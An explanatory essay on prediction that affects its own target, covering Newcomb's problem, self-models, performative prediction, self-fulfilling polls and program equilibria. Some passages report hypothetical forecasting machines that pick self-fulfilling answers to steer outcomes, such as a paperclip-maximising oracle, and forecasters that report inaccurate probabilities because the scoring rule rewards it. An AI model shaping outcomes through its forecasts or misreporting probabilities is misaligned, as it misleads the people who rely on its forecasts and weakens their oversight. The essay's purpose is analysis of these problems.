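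Scriven replied that the contrarian may want to prove such an onlooker wrong too, and may know everything the onlooker knows. But he conceded that a contrarian with n options can falsify at most n − 1 predictors. If one predictor says red and another says green, a machine that can only light a red or a green lamp will prove one of the predictors right.

The order of the two claims also matters for Wolpert's theorems. He proves that for any single function of the universe's history, some device infers it. He adds that the limits are often irrelevant in practice, because people usually want a device to answer particular questions, not every possible one. He counts any pair of functions that meets his definition as a device. That breadth strengthens his impossibility theorems, but it also means that his positive result doesn't show that anyone could build the device.

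A contrarian can't deliberately reverse a forecast they haven't seen. In an example from the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, the predictor writes down what a person will do and seals the paper in an envelope, which no one opens until the person has chosen. In the notation of Rummens and Cuypers, A no longer depends on P, so P = A can hold. Repeating the procedure a hundred times would give an estimate of the predictor's accuracy.

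Like the envelope, the opaque box in Newcomb's problem hides the prediction. If the box were made of glass, a contrarian could take both boxes when it held the million and only that box when it was empty. The predictor would be wrong either way.

Sealing the envelope helps only if the person cannot work out what is in it. The philosophy student in Neal's story could work it out, because Cassandra had asked her only whether she was a philosophy student. If she had wanted to prove Cassandra wrong, she could have taken the opaque box alone. She could not have deliberately proved wrong a forecast that took more calculation than she could do in the time, even if she had known exactly how Cassandra made it. Lewis and Richardson described this comparison of computing power, and here the predictor can have the advantage.

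The person can also let chance decide. Scriven notes that picking at random among n options reduces the predictor's chance of success to 1/n, or one half in Newcomb's problem. On the view of quantum theory he thought best supported, a quantum randomizer is unpredictable in principle. Neither sealing the envelope nor moving the predictor outside the world would then help, because the difficulty does not depend on the predictor being part of what it predicts.

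## The reply that only the predictor's effects on the world need modelling

Sealing a forecast in an envelope hides it from a contrarian, but the predictor is still part of the world. If a world-model has to include everything in the world, it has to include the predictor. The usual reply is that a forecast of the agent needs to include only what affects the agent, and the predictor's inner workings affect the agent only through their output.

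To state this exactly, split the world into the predictor and everything else. Write m for the predictor's complete internal state and w for the state of everything else. Suppose that the predictor affects the rest of the world only through one quantity, a, such as a spoken forecast or the heat from a computer. This quantity is the channel. The target's choice y then depends only on w and a:

y = g(w, a).

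The state m doesn't appear in the rule g, so two predictors with different workings but the same a would lead the target to make the same choice. A predictor that has w, a and g can therefore work out y without modelling m, which avoids the regress.

In the 100-bit world, the 60-bit predictor could not simulate its own future because it would have needed a working copy of all 100 bits. But suppose it affects the other 40 bits only through a single bit, which stays fixed during the forecast. A model of those 40 bits and the single bit takes up 41 bits, so the predictor has room to run it.

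Storing a pointer to the predictor is not equivalent to modelling only its effects. In *What hypotheticals in the Newcomb problem might one have to fight*, an online discussion of the regress, one participant suggests that Newcomb's predictor could "just store a reference to itself". Another answers that the simulated predictor's memory would come to differ from the real one's. An effects-only model avoids this problem because it contains no simulated predictor.

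### A proof that the effects are enough

Research on planning with several agents contains a formal version of the reply. Oliehoek, Witwicki and Kaelbling (2019), in *A Sufficient Statistic for Influence in Structured Multiagent Environments*, give the example of a waiter who may not need to know how the cook prepares the food, only how long it will take. In the general case, they take one agent in a large system, hold the other agents' policies fixed, and replace the distant parts of the system with a summary of their influence. They prove that an agent who plans with this smaller model does exactly as well as one who plans with the full model.

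But the smaller model has to store more of the past. *Influence-Augmented Online Planning for Complex Environments* (2020) explains that once a model drops the outside variables, their influence depends on the history of what happened nearby. Suppose the waiter sends an order at 7:00 and the dish takes 20 minutes. A model of the kitchen would show how far along the dish was. Without one, the waiter has to remember when the order went in. *Loss Bounds for Approximate Influence-Based Abstraction* (2020) limits this record to the past events and actions that help to predict the influence. Likewise, a predictor that leaves out its own workings may have to store what question it received and when it started.

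The proof doesn't quite settle the matter for a predictor, because the waiter leaves another agent, the cook, out of its model, whereas the predictor leaves out itself. Oliehoek and colleagues also assume a full model in advance, and derive the influence from that model and the other agents' policies. For a predictor, that would mean deriving *a* from its own program, which the reply was supposed to avoid. The theorem shows that *a* is enough once the predictor has it, but not that the predictor can get it with little computation.

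### Sealed forecasts, waste heat and announcements

In the easiest case, the predictor has no effect on the outcome. A predictor in London seals a forecast of what someone in Lima will order for dinner, and the diner never hears of it. The model must include the diner, the menu and whatever else in Lima affects the order, in as much detail as the order depends on, but it can leave out the predictor.

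Newcomb's problem is close to this case. The agent knows that there is a predictor and thinks about it, but those thoughts are part of the agent, so a model of the agent's brain already includes them. If the agent pictures the predictor as a visiting graduate student with a brain scanner, the simulation has to include that picture, even if it is wrong, but it doesn't have to include the real scanner. An agent that reasons about the predictor's actual program is harder to handle. The contents of the opaque box depend on the forecast, but the agent can't see them before choosing. To forecast the agent's winnings as well, the predictor would also need a and the payoff table.

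Even a predictor that leaves itself out may have a very large world to model. The participant who raised the regress in the Newcomb discussion also imagines an agent who chooses according to the mass in a small, very distant region of space. Light from that region reaches the agent's telescope only after the predictor has filled the boxes. The participant concludes that the predictor would have to simulate the entire universe. But the predictor's workings don't affect the region, so the example gives it no reason to simulate itself. The predictor's difficulty is that it doesn't know the region's mass. If half of all such regions have enough mass to change the agent's choice, a predictor with no other information would be right only half the time.

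A predictor can also affect its target without announcing anything. Suppose a computer in a woman's office is forecasting whether she will open the window before noon. The office is at 21°C, each kilowatt-hour that the computer uses warms it by half a degree, and she opens the window if the temperature reaches 25°C. The computer affects her only through its energy use, so the model can treat it as an electric heater. The model can ignore what the computer is calculating, because any calculation that used the same energy would warm the room equally.

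The computer may not be able to work out in advance how much energy its forecast will take, since that includes the energy needed for the estimate itself. But a range is often enough. If it will use between 2 and 4 kilowatt-hours, the office will end up between 22°C and 23°C, and the window will stay shut either way. If she opened the window at 22.5°C, the computer would need to predict whether it was going to use at least 3 kilowatt-hours. A programmer could settle this by limiting the computer to 2.5 kilowatt-hours.

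Similarly, a firm predicting whether it will run out of cash by December has to count the cost of the forecasting, but it can give its forecasters a fixed budget and ignore their methods.

When the predictor announces its forecast, the forecast is the channel through which it affects the target. The model has to include the announcement, in as much detail as the target takes in, and how the target would respond to each possible announcement. The response function f describes these responses, where f(a) is the outcome if the predictor announces a. With two possible forecasts, the predictor can simulate the target once with each announcement, and neither simulation needs to contain the predictor.

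The predictor then has to find an announcement that comes true. There is none for the lamp machine, since f(red) = green and f(green) = red. So the effects-only reply defeats the regress argument in this case, but not the argument from contrarians.

### A predictor that adds detail only where it helps

The rule y = g(w, a) is of little use to a predictor that has no room for w. John Maxwell (2019), in *The Dualist Predict-O-Matic ($100 prize)*, describes a design for such a predictor, in response to Demski's story about an imaginary forecasting machine called the Predict-O-Matic. Maxwell's version models the whole world coarsely, mostly to find out what matters for the question. It then "zooms in" on whatever seems especially relevant, modelling that in more detail, and repeats the process on its parts. Maxwell calls it a dualist because it gives no special treatment to the object in its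 world-model that happens to be itself. It learns about itself by observation, much as a neuroscientist learns about brains.

Suppose the coarse model indicates that the machine's own next forecast matters for the answer. The machine then starts to simulate itself in more detail, and Maxwell thinks a naive version might never finish. A better version could have a monitor that detects when part of the model is using a lot of computation without useful results, and replaces that part with a coarser one. The machine might also have too little data about itself to build a detailed self-model. Either way, it could end up representing itself by its track record, such as a history of gloomy forecasts that came true because people heard them.

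Maxwell offered $100 for a clear account of how such a machine could go wrong. The commenter evhub doubts that training would produce a dualist machine, because training favours simple models. A machine with separate machinery for forecasting and for representing itself would store much of the same information twice, so a simpler machine would use its forecasting machinery for both. Maxwell answers that a learning algorithm doesn't start with information about its own code, just as a file-compression program has no special ability to compress its own source code. But evhub thinks the comparison fails for systems like the language model GPT-2, because training produces nearly all of their forecasting machinery, so the information is already in the trained model.

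They did not settle the question. If evhub is right, the monitor matters more, because reusing the machinery saves memory but not time. The instruction "run your own forecasting procedure" is a very short self-model, but a machine that follows it is simulating itself again.

Lukas Finnveden objected that whether the machine learns to account for its own influence depends on how it is trained. If it learns from a fixed collection of past situations and outcomes, its forecasts cannot affect the outcomes its trainers score it on. If the trainers have it forecast future events and score it afterwards, they will favour a machine that accounts for its own influence, because more of its forecasts will come true. Maxwell conceded this for a machine rewarded for being right about the future, but said he had been thinking of ordinary learning from examples.

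Vanessa Kosoy gives an example in which the machine has no self-model and its influence takes over anyway. On every round it forecasts A or B. If it forecasts A, then A happens 99 percent of the time. If it forecasts B, then B always happens. The machine assumes that A has some fixed probability, whatever it forecasts, and estimates that probability from the record. It then picks its forecasts at random with the estimated odds. Write q for the share of rounds in which it forecasts B. The share in which B happens is

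q + 0.01(1 − q),

which is larger than q unless q is already 1. The record therefore always contains slightly more Bs than the machine has been forecasting. The machine raises q to match, and in the long run it forecasts B every time. If it starts at q = 0.5 and updates q after each long batch of rounds, q reaches about 0.82 after 100 batches.

The machine is right at least 99 percent of the time throughout, so its accuracy doesn't show that its model is wrong about what would happen if it forecast A. By the end, the model assigns A almost no probability, although announcing A would make A happen 99 times in 100. Leaving out the channel doesn't lower this machine's score, but it makes the model useless for deciding what the machine should announce.

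The commenter Bunthut argues that even a coarse self-model can cause trouble. Suppose the machine models itself as a metal box that always outputs the self-fulfilling forecast that leads to the most paperclips. Someone asks it how likely their digital records are to survive for 100 years. That depends on how well the person looks after the records, which depends on the machine's answer. The machine computes which answers would come true if announced. The lowest of these probabilities would make the person rely most on paper, and so on paperclips, so the machine gives that answer, which turns out to be correct.

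The description of the box is correct too, but only because the machine used it. This is a problem for the effects-only reply, which treats *a* as a fact the predictor can look up. Here the self-model helps determine *a*, so a machine with a different self-model could have given a different answer and also been right.

### An action that stops the agent from acting

*World-models containing self-models*, an online post, gives a simple example in which an effects-only model fails. A system learns by trying actions and collecting rewards, which is called reinforcement learning. It builds a model that predicts the next state of the world and the reward from the current state and an action. To choose what to do, it searches possible sequences of actions for the one with the highest predicted total reward. The actions are the channel through which the system affects the world, and the model leaves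 out the process that selects them.

One action gives a fairly large reward but forces the system to do nothing for the rest of the episode, after which the environment resets. For example, suppose an episode has ten steps and ordinary work earns a reward of 1 per step. A button that works only once gives a reward of 4 but prevents any further work in that episode.

| | Actual total | Total predicted by the search |
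|---|---|---|
| Never press the button | 10 | 10 |
| Press it at the first step | 4 | 13 |
| Press it at the last step | 13 | 13 |

The search adds the button's 4 to nine steps of ordinary work no matter when the system presses the button, so the system has no reason to wait until the end. More experience doesn't help, because the model cannot record that pressing the button leads to doing nothing, even though every early press gives the system accurate data about what happens when it does nothing.

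Q-learning and SARSA, two widely used methods for estimating how much reward an action will lead to, have a similar gap. They assume that the system will choose its next action optimally and that nothing will interfere, according to the survey *Causal Machine Learning* (2022). *Discovering Agents* (2022) considers systems whose decisions a human can override, and concludes that such a system will generally do worse if it ignores what it knows about how the override works.

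The post's author, whom another participant calls Daniel, proposes that the system also learn which states follow which, without reference to actions. It would use the original model for the action under consideration and this succession model for every later step. The succession model describes what actually follows each state, so it reflects what the system usually does there and what it cannot do. In the ten-step example, it would predict nine steps without reward after an early press, lowering the predicted total for pressing first from 13 to the correct 4.

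The succession model is a rough self-model, although it contains nothing about how the system decides. Because it summarises past behaviour, it goes out of date when that behaviour changes. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) develops a more general approach, in which an agent predicts its own actions along with what it will observe. The agent's hypotheses describe itself and its surroundings together, including how it learns, so they can allow for changes in its behaviour. Its predictions converge on the truth if the true hypothesis is among those it considers, which is hard to guarantee.

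Jessica, a commenter on Daniel's post, objects that his fix "marginalizes over the agent", meaning that the system learns to predict the outcome directly and ignores the agent in between. Suppose the system's program contains an instruction to shut down on receiving a certain message, which it has never received. The record contains no such shutdown, so the succession model will predict that the system carries on as usual after the message, even though the code shows that it would shut down.

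Daniel replies that he does want the system to learn a model of the world with a model of itself inside it. Jessica answers that learning a model that maps states to states still doesn't involve reasoning about source code, and she calculates why such reasoning is hard. If the system considers every hypothesis up to l bits long and runs each one for up to t steps, it needs about 2ˡ × t steps. A hypothesis about the system therefore has t steps to work out the result of a computation 2ˡ times as long. If l is 20, it has one step for every 1,048,576 of the system's. Daniel accepts that this is a real problem, and they agree that the underlying difficulty is reasoning about computations too large to run.

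Jessica is right about the unread message, but the objection matters less for a system that keeps encountering familiar situations. With the button, for example, a few early presses give the succession model enough data.

### When the reply holds

A predictor can leave out its own workings only if its model includes every channel through which it affects the target. Someone playing a video game affects the game only through the controller. A predictor that is part of the world may affect the target through channels its programmers didn't foresee. Demski and Garrabrant describe the environment of an embedded agent as "not of type 'function'", meaning it doesn't come with a fixed set of inputs and outputs. If the programmers of the office computer allow for its heat, but the woman opens the window to get away from the noise of its fan, the forecast will be wrong however accurately they modelled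 the heat.

The predictor must also be able to get the value of each channel without running itself. Somebody may have fixed the value in advance, as with the energy limit, or every plausible value may lead to the same outcome. The predictor can also try each value in turn. This is easy when the forecast concerns one choice between two options, but a joint forecast of 20 such choices has more than a million possible announcements (2²⁰). Otherwise, the predictor may be able to estimate the value from its record. In the comments on Maxwell's post, Demski suggests that a predictor could become good at guessing its own forecasts if they change slowly enough for it to learn the pattern.

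Finally, the events the predictor forecasts must not depend on choices it has yet to make. The system with the button did not meet this condition, because its total reward depended on what it would do, or be unable to do, later in the episode. A predictor that says on Monday whether an investor will sell on Friday may have to allow for the forecast it will publish on Thursday. It could estimate that forecast from its past forecasts, but then it would be using a self-model. It also needs a self-model if the investor is trying to predict it. Meulemans and colleagues argue that an accurate model of the investor then has to include the investor's beliefs about what the predictor will do. The predictor in the standard Newcomb's problem has an easier task, because it has no choices left to make once it has filled the opaque box.

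## Forecasts that change what they forecast

A predictor of the lamp machine can write only "red" or "green" on the slip, and writing either word makes the prediction false. But many forecasts are numbers, such as a vote share or the chance of a bank run, and can take values in between. If announcing 40 percent leads to a result above 40 percent, and announcing 70 percent leads to a result below 70 percent, then some figure between the two may come true when announced.

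Such a forecast is a fixed point of the response function f, meaning that f(a) = a. A predictor that knows f can look for a fixed point by working out the response to one announcement after another, without simulating itself.

### The 1954 results

In 1948 the sociologist Robert Merton described self-fulfilling prophecies, which come true because people act on them. His work raised doubt about whether social scientists could publish a forecast and still be right. Two papers answered this doubt in 1954. *The Predictability of Social Events*, by Grunberg and Modigliani, dealt with markets, and a paper by the economist Herbert Simon dealt with election polls.

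*A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions* (Palacio-Vera, 2023) describes the market model. Suppliers' price expectations depend on the public forecast P, and the market price depends on those expectations, so the price is a function R(P). Grunberg and Modigliani showed that a correct public forecast exists if R is continuous and bounded. They concluded that the main difficulty in social forecasting lies in private forecasts, which nobody announces.

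Both papers relied on Brouwer's fixed-point theorem. For a single number between 0 and 1, a simpler argument is enough. Let f be continuous, with values between 0 and 1, and define

g(a) = f(a) − a.

Then g(0) = f(0), which is at least 0, and g(1) = f(1) − 1, which is at most 0. Because g is continuous, it must equal 0 at some a in [0, 1], and at that point f(a) = a.

Consider a town election in which 40 percent of voters will certainly vote for the challenger and 30 percent will certainly vote for the incumbent. The other 30 percent follow the polls. Each of them votes for the challenger with a probability equal to her announced share, and if nobody publishes a poll, they all vote for the incumbent. Her share is then

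f(a) = 0.4 + 0.3a.

A pollster who keeps quiet can correctly forecast 40 percent. If the pollster publishes that figure, 12 percent of the town's voters switch to her, and she wins with 52 percent. Publishing 0.52 would give her 0.556, and publishing 0.556 would give her 0.567. Each correction leaves 30 percent of the previous distance to the fixed point, which is the solution of a = 0.4 + 0.3a:

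a = 0.4 / 0.7 ≈ 0.571.

The pollster can do all of this arithmetic before publishing anything, then announce 57.1 percent and be right.

The followers might instead favour whoever is behind. If each votes for the challenger with probability 1 − a, then f(a) = 0.7 − 0.3a and the fixed point is 0.538. Successive corrections from 0.4 now alternate above and below the fixed point, at 0.58, 0.526 and 0.542. Researchers call favouring the leader a bandwagon effect and favouring whoever is behind an underdog effect. Lammers, Bukowski and colleagues note in *Disentangling the Factors Behind Shifting Voting Intentions* that published work differs on how strong each effect is.

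One objection to Simon's proof is that votes come in whole numbers, so a real response function moves in steps and isn't continuous. This hardly matters in a large electorate. If the town has 10,000 voters and the true result is the smooth f rounded to the nearest vote, a published forecast equal to the smooth fixed point will be off by at most half a vote. The objection is more serious when the outcome depends on one person's decision.

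### How well the forecaster must know the response

To find the fixed point this way, a forecaster must know f, including how many people will believe the forecast. As Palacio-Vera points out, each level of belief gives a different fixed point, so a correct public forecast may exist without any forecaster discovering it.

Small mistakes about f can also have large effects. If f(a) = c + sa, the fixed point is c/(1 − s), so an error of one percentage point in c moves the fixed point by 1/(1 − s) points. That is 1.4 points when s is 0.3, but 20 points when s is 0.95.

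*Conformal Prediction at Performative Equilibrium* (2026) examines the case where this sensitivity reaches 1. It constructs two almost identical response rules, one with a fixed point near 0 and the other with a fixed point near 1. The forecasting method must give a set of possible outcomes that contains the true one with a chosen frequency. In simulations with at least 5,000 observations, the method gave the useless answer "0 or 1" more than 99.7 percent of the time. Larger samples did not help, because the construction makes the two rules more alike as the sample grows.

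*Forecasting with Feedback* (2023) finds that if a forecaster knows exactly how a decision-maker will react to a forecast, the most accurate forecast fully corrects for the reaction and is unbiased. If the reaction is uncertain, the forecaster must trade off bias against variance. A forecaster who knows how uncertain the reaction is may therefore do best by announcing a number they expect to be wrong.

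To see the trade-off, suppose that 40 percent of the town is committed to the challenger, and the followers are equally likely to be 10 or 50 percent of voters. If the pollster announces 57.1 percent, the challenger gets 45.7 or 68.6 percent, and the forecast is right on average. If the pollster announces 52.8 percent, the challenger gets 45.3 or 66.4 percent, an average of 55.8. This forecast is three points too low on average, but its mean squared error is smaller (about 121 squared percentage points, compared with 131), because the result depends less on the uncertain number of followers when the announced figure is lower.

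In *On the predictability of economic events*, Jordan (1980) found a further limit on the 1954 result. In a model of a whole economy under uncertainty, a statistically correct public forecast may not exist unless it is based on a very narrow class of data.

### When the response jumps

Suppose a school publishes each student's probability of passing an exam, and a student gets a tutor exactly when that figure is below 0.5. One student will certainly pass with a tutor and certainly fail without one. Then

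f(a) = 1 if a is below 0.5, and f(a) = 0 otherwise.

No forecast is a fixed point, because none matches the result it leads to. The student gets the tutor and passes if the forecast is below 0.5, and fails if it is 0.5 or higher. If the school resets the forecast to match each result, it alternates between 1 and 0 forever. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) shows this with the same rule. If the school judges forecasts by squared error, the best one is 0.5, although the student who receives it always fails.

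Public schools often use a threshold like this, assigning help to students whose predicted chance of graduating falls below it, according to *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026). The paper cites an earlier study of students in Wisconsin, which found that the likelihood of graduating jumps at the threshold.

A fixed point returns if the response is gradual. Suppose the chance of getting a tutor falls steadily from 1 at a forecast of 0.45 to 0 at a forecast of 0.55. Between those figures,

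f(a) = (0.55 − a) / 0.1,

and f(0.5) = 0.5. However, repeated correction no longer finds the fixed point. A first forecast of 0.51 leads to 0.4, then 1, then 0, and after that the forecasts alternate between 1 and 0. The predictor can search by halving instead. The outcome is above the forecast at 0.3 and below it at 0.7, so a fixed point lies between them, and testing the midpoint shows which half contains it.

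The school could also keep its sharp threshold and toss a coin to decide whether a student whose forecast is exactly 0.5 gets the tutor. Then f(0.5) = 0.5, so 0.5 becomes a fixed point, but a student whose forecast is 0.499 still always gets the tutor. Reflective oracles, which are idealised predictors of agents that consult them, randomise in a similar way.

Smoothing and coin-tossing both require the target to cooperate. A contrarian trying to prove the predictor wrong would have no reason to replace a firm response with a coin toss. Both methods also change what people can learn from the forecast. A published figure of 0.5 is now correct as a probability, but the student can't learn from it whether they will pass.

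### Several forecasts that would all come true

The theorem guarantees at least one fixed point, and there may be more. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, imagine a newspaper that publishes the probability of a run on a bank. Readers use the forecast to decide whether to withdraw their money. If the newspaper announces the probability a, the actual probability is

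f(a) = a − 1.5(a − 0.1)(a − 0.6)(a − 0.9).

The last term is zero at 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9, so a forecast of 10, 60 or 90 percent would be correct. An honest newspaper could publish any of these figures, and its choice would determine whether the bank probably survives. It could not choose between 10 and 90 percent on the basis of accuracy.

The starting figure also determines which forecast repeated correction reaches. From 0.55 the forecasts fall to 0.1, and from 0.65 they rise to 0.9. They stay at 0.6 only if they start there, because f has a slope of 1.225 at that point, so each correction moves nearby forecasts farther away.

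Demski's parable of the Predict-O-Matic, which prompted Maxwell's design for a dualist machine, is about a forecasting machine that might make self-fulfilling prophecies. An engineer in the story argues that the machine doesn't separate its answer from the observation it expects, so the probability of the observation given the forecast is the probability of an event given itself, which is one.

Maxwell objected that the machine cannot take its forecast as given while it is still working it out. Demski replied that a machine can end up at a fixed point without searching for one. Suppose a person often asks the machine what they will do, and tends to do what it predicts if they can see how. The forecasts make the person's behaviour a little more regular, the machine learns the new pattern, and its next forecasts make the behaviour more regular still.

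In a follow-up post, *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies Aren’t Always About Self-Awareness*, Maxwell describes other ways for this to happen. The machine might have information about another predictor whose forecasts always seem to come true. While generating a story about the future, it calculates that if the other predictor forecasts X, X′ will happen. Because that conflicts with the predictor's record, the machine changes the forecast in the story to X′, which changes the outcome again. It repeats this until forecast and outcome agree, without needing a model of itself. In reply to a reader, Maxwell conceded that the process might get stuck, because a change that improves one part of the story can make another part worse. He still expected a good search to tend towards a fixed point, since stories in which the forecast comes true are among the most plausible.

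Asking a question repeatedly can have the same effect. If the machine's input includes its last announced answer and it accounts for people's response to that answer, each new answer is another correction.

Maxwell's most surprising case begins with a machine that simulates itself but underestimates its own computing power. Each simulated copy in the regress is then smaller than the one above it, and the first to crash may be near the bottom. The copy just above the crashed one forecasts a world in which the machine has announced nothing. The next copy up forecasts the response to that forecast, and each higher level adds another correction.

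In the town election, the copy just above the crash would forecast 0.4, and the next three levels would forecast 0.52, 0.556 and 0.567. If the top machine announced 0.567, the challenger would get 0.570, so a regress that broke off after a few levels would still give a forecast accurate to about a third of a percentage point. With the tutor rule, the levels would alternate between 1 and 0, and adding levels would never help. The number of levels a predictor needs therefore depends on how strongly the outcome responds to the forecast.

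Maxwell suggests avoiding self-fulfilling forecasts by asking the machine what would happen if everyone ignored its forecasts. For the election, the answer would be 40 percent, which is the correct private forecast but would be wrong if the pollster published it and people believed it. People who wanted to change the outcome could then ask what effect a particular action would have.

### Retraining on data that the forecasts have changed

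A forecaster who doesn't know f can announce a forecast, observe the result and try again. Companies do this when they retrain a statistical model on recent data. Perdomo and colleagues call forecasts that affect their target "performative". In their example, a bank charges an applicant a high interest rate because its model predicts default, and the high rate makes default more likely.

Using a model with settings θ results in data with distribution D(θ). A loss function assigns a penalty to each error. The model θ is performatively stable if no other model has a lower expected loss on D(θ). Retraining on those data would return the same model. When the model is a single announced number and the loss is squared error, the best forecast is the average outcome, so the stable models are the fixed points of f.

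Perdomo and colleagues prove that repeated retraining converges to a unique stable model if

ε < γ/β.

Here ε measures how far the data can move when the model changes by one unit. The number γ is the least curvature of the loss, meaning how quickly the penalty must rise away from the best model, and β limits how sharply the slope of the loss can change when the model or the data change. For squared error, γ and β are equal, so the condition is ε < 1. In the town election ε is 0.3, and each round of retraining leaves 30 percent of the remaining distance.

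The proof also requires γ to be positive. If the loss has no curvature, retraining can alternate between 1 and −1 forever, no matter how weakly the forecasts affect the data.

Much of the later work tries to relax these conditions. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, classifies problems by how much the forecaster knows about the map from models to data. *Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction* (Khorsandi, Gupta and Mofakhami, 2024) proves that retraining on data from earlier rounds as well as the latest one converges for a broader class of problems. Smaller corrections can help for a similar reason. If f has a slope of −1.5 near its fixed point, a full correction multiplies the error by −1.5, whereas correcting halfway multiplies it by −0.25.

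When forecasts have strong effects, finding a single stable model can be hard even if one exists. Farina and Perdomo report a 2026 result by Anagnostides and others that the problem is PPAD-complete when ε is clearly above γ/β. PPAD-complete problems are the hardest in PPAD, a class of problems that always have a solution, and nobody knows a fast way to solve them.

Farina and Perdomo avoid this difficulty and the threshold problem by letting the forecaster choose at random among several models. They call such a mixture stable if no single model would have had a lower loss on the data that the mixture produced. They prove that, whatever the response, forecasters can reach a stable mixture with a no-regret algorithm, a learning method whose average loss approaches that of the best single model in hindsight.

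In the example of the student and the tutor, the school could publish 0.49 half the time and 0.5 the other half. The student passes after the first figure and fails after the second, so the average squared error is 0.255. The best constant forecast for that record of passes and failures is 0.5, with a squared error of 0.25, so the mixture is stable to within 0.005. The random choice stops the endless retraining, but it doesn't make the forecasts informative. Each forecast is still wrong by about a half, even though anyone who knew the tutor rule could predict every result from the published figure.

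The method requires the forecaster to put many models into use. That can be the main limitation for a company such as a social media platform, which may have plenty of data but be able to introduce a new model only a few dozen times a year. Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments*, give a method that needs far fewer models, with the number growing roughly in proportion to the number of parameters times the logarithm of the precision required. They also prove that if ε is at most γ/β, and the loss meets the conditions of the 2020 theorem, the average of the models in the mixture is itself a stable model. Averaging doesn't work for the tutor rule, because the average of 0.49 and 0.5 is another forecast that brings a tutor and a pass.

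### Scores that reward inaccurate forecasts

A forecaster who knows f and can find a fixed point may still have no incentive to announce it. A scoring rule assigns forecasters a score based on the probability they announced and what happened. It is strictly proper if, when the forecast doesn't affect the outcome, forecasters get the best expected score only by reporting what they believe. Squared error, where a smaller error is a better score, is strictly proper.

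Oesterheld and colleagues prove that this guarantee fails when forecasts affect outcomes. For every strictly proper rule, there is a response function that has only one fixed point, and some other forecast gets a better expected score than that fixed point. They also show that for smooth response functions drawn at random, under mild conditions, the best-scoring forecast is almost never a fixed point unless it lies at an extreme, such as 0 or 1.

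To see why, suppose that f(a) = 0.4 + 0.3a is now the probability that a candidate wins when the forecaster announces the probability a. Write q for f(a). The expected squared error is

(a − q)² + q(1 − q).

The first term measures how inaccurate the forecast is, and the second how uncertain the outcome is. Substituting for q gives

0.4 − 0.5a + 0.4a²,

which is smallest when a = 0.625. A forecaster who announces 62.5 percent knows that the actual probability will then be 58.75 percent. The expected error is 0.2438, slightly better than the 0.2449 for the honest forecast of 57.1 percent. Overstating her chances costs some accuracy but makes the result more certain, and the score rewards both.

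In this example the inaccuracy is under four percentage points. To see how large it might be in general, Oesterheld and colleagues generated 1,000 random linear response functions for forecasts over five outcomes, and found the best-scoring forecast for 948 of them (the other runs took too long). The average distance between the list of announced probabilities and the list of actual ones was 0.100. These are toy models, but they suggest the problem isn't confined to specially constructed cases.

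A reader who knew f could work out the true probability from the inflated forecast. But Oesterheld and colleagues assume that only the forecaster knows f, so they look for scoring rules that would make the forecast itself reliable. With two outcomes and a limit on how strongly forecasts affect them, for any desired level of accuracy there is a rule that makes the best-scoring forecast that accurate. However, the stakes would have to vary enormously with the probability. A human forecaster might have millions of dollars at stake on accuracy near two thirds, and only a few cents near one half. For three or more outcomes, no proper scoring rule can guarantee arbitrarily high accuracy.

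Their alternative is to change how the forecaster learns. At each step, the trainer treats the outcome probabilities as fixed and adjusts only the forecast to match them, then updates the probabilities and repeats. *Stop-gradients lead to fixed point predictions* does this with a "stop-gradient", a machine-learning technique that makes the training procedure treat one quantity as a constant. In the candidate's case, an announcement of 62.5 percent would move down towards 58.75, and the adjustments would stop only at 57.1.

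Prediction markets also come close to fixed points if every trader is small, because no trader can gain much by using the market's forecast to influence the outcome. When there are several fixed points, the one that either method reaches can depend on accidents such as where the process started. A newspaper could end up forecasting a 90 percent chance of a bank run because its first guess was 65 percent.

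## When the target also models the predictor

In the bank-run example, readers respond to a figure the newspaper has already published. Suppose instead that depositors must decide tonight and the newspaper publishes tomorrow. A depositor who knows how the newspaper makes its forecasts may try to predict the figure, and withdraw her money if she expects it to be gloomy. To forecast the run, the newspaper therefore has to model how depositors predict its forecast.

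The effects-only reply is not enough here. On that reply, a predictor can leave out its own workings because they affect the target only through its output. But a depositor who goes through the newspaper's procedure step by step has a copy of those workings in her head, so a newspaper that simulates her has to simulate the copy too. If she has only a rough idea of the procedure ("they're usually gloomy"), the newspaper can treat that idea as one more fact about her, and there is no regress.

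Write A for the predictor and B for the target. If each simulates the other, A runs B, which runs A, which runs B:

A(B(A(B(…)))).

Suppose program A only runs program B and returns B's output, while B only runs A and returns A's output. A needs at least one more step than B to finish, and B needs at least one more than A, so neither ever halts. The task itself still contains no contradiction, because if both programs output "yes", or both output "no", each would be right about the other.

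Other games have no consistent answer. *Reflective Oracles* (Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano, 2015) uses matching pennies, in which Ann and Ben each choose heads or tails. Ann wins a dollar if the choices match, and Ben wins if they differ. Suppose that both are deterministic programs with unlimited computing power and each other's source code. If each could foresee the other's choice, Ann would match Ben's choice and Ben would choose differently from Ann, which is impossible for the same reason that Wolpert's two devices cannot both be right. So mutual simulation may never stop and, separately, there may be no consistent answer for it to find.

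### Ending the chain at random

Most work on the stopping problem uses the prisoner's dilemma. In one version, each of two players can cooperate by paying $1 to give the other $3, or defect by keeping the dollar. If both cooperate, each gains $2. But a player is $1 better off defecting whatever the other does, so according to standard game theory, both should defect, and then neither gains anything.

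In 2004 Moshe Tennenholtz studied games in which players submit programs that read each other's source code before choosing. Mutual cooperation can then be stable. For example, both players can submit a program that cooperates if the opponent's text is identical to its own and otherwise defects. This is a program equilibrium, meaning neither player would gain by submitting a different program. But it is fragile because slightly different versions of the program will defect against each other, as Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) point out in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*.

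A program that runs its opponent and copies the result would treat both versions alike, but against itself it would never halt. Oesterheld (2018), in *Robust program equilibrium*, fixes this by giving the chain a random end. His program, the ε-grounded FairBot, follows two rules:

- With probability ε, cooperate without looking at the opponent.
- Otherwise, simulate the opponent playing against this program, and do what it does.

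When two such programs meet, each simulation may start another, but eventually one of them cooperates outright. Each program above it copies that move, up to and including the real one. If ε is 0.05, the chain contains 1/0.05 = 20 programs on average, counting the real one. About six chains in 1,000 contain more than 100. Every simulation in the chain is also a correct forecast, since the real opponent cooperates too.

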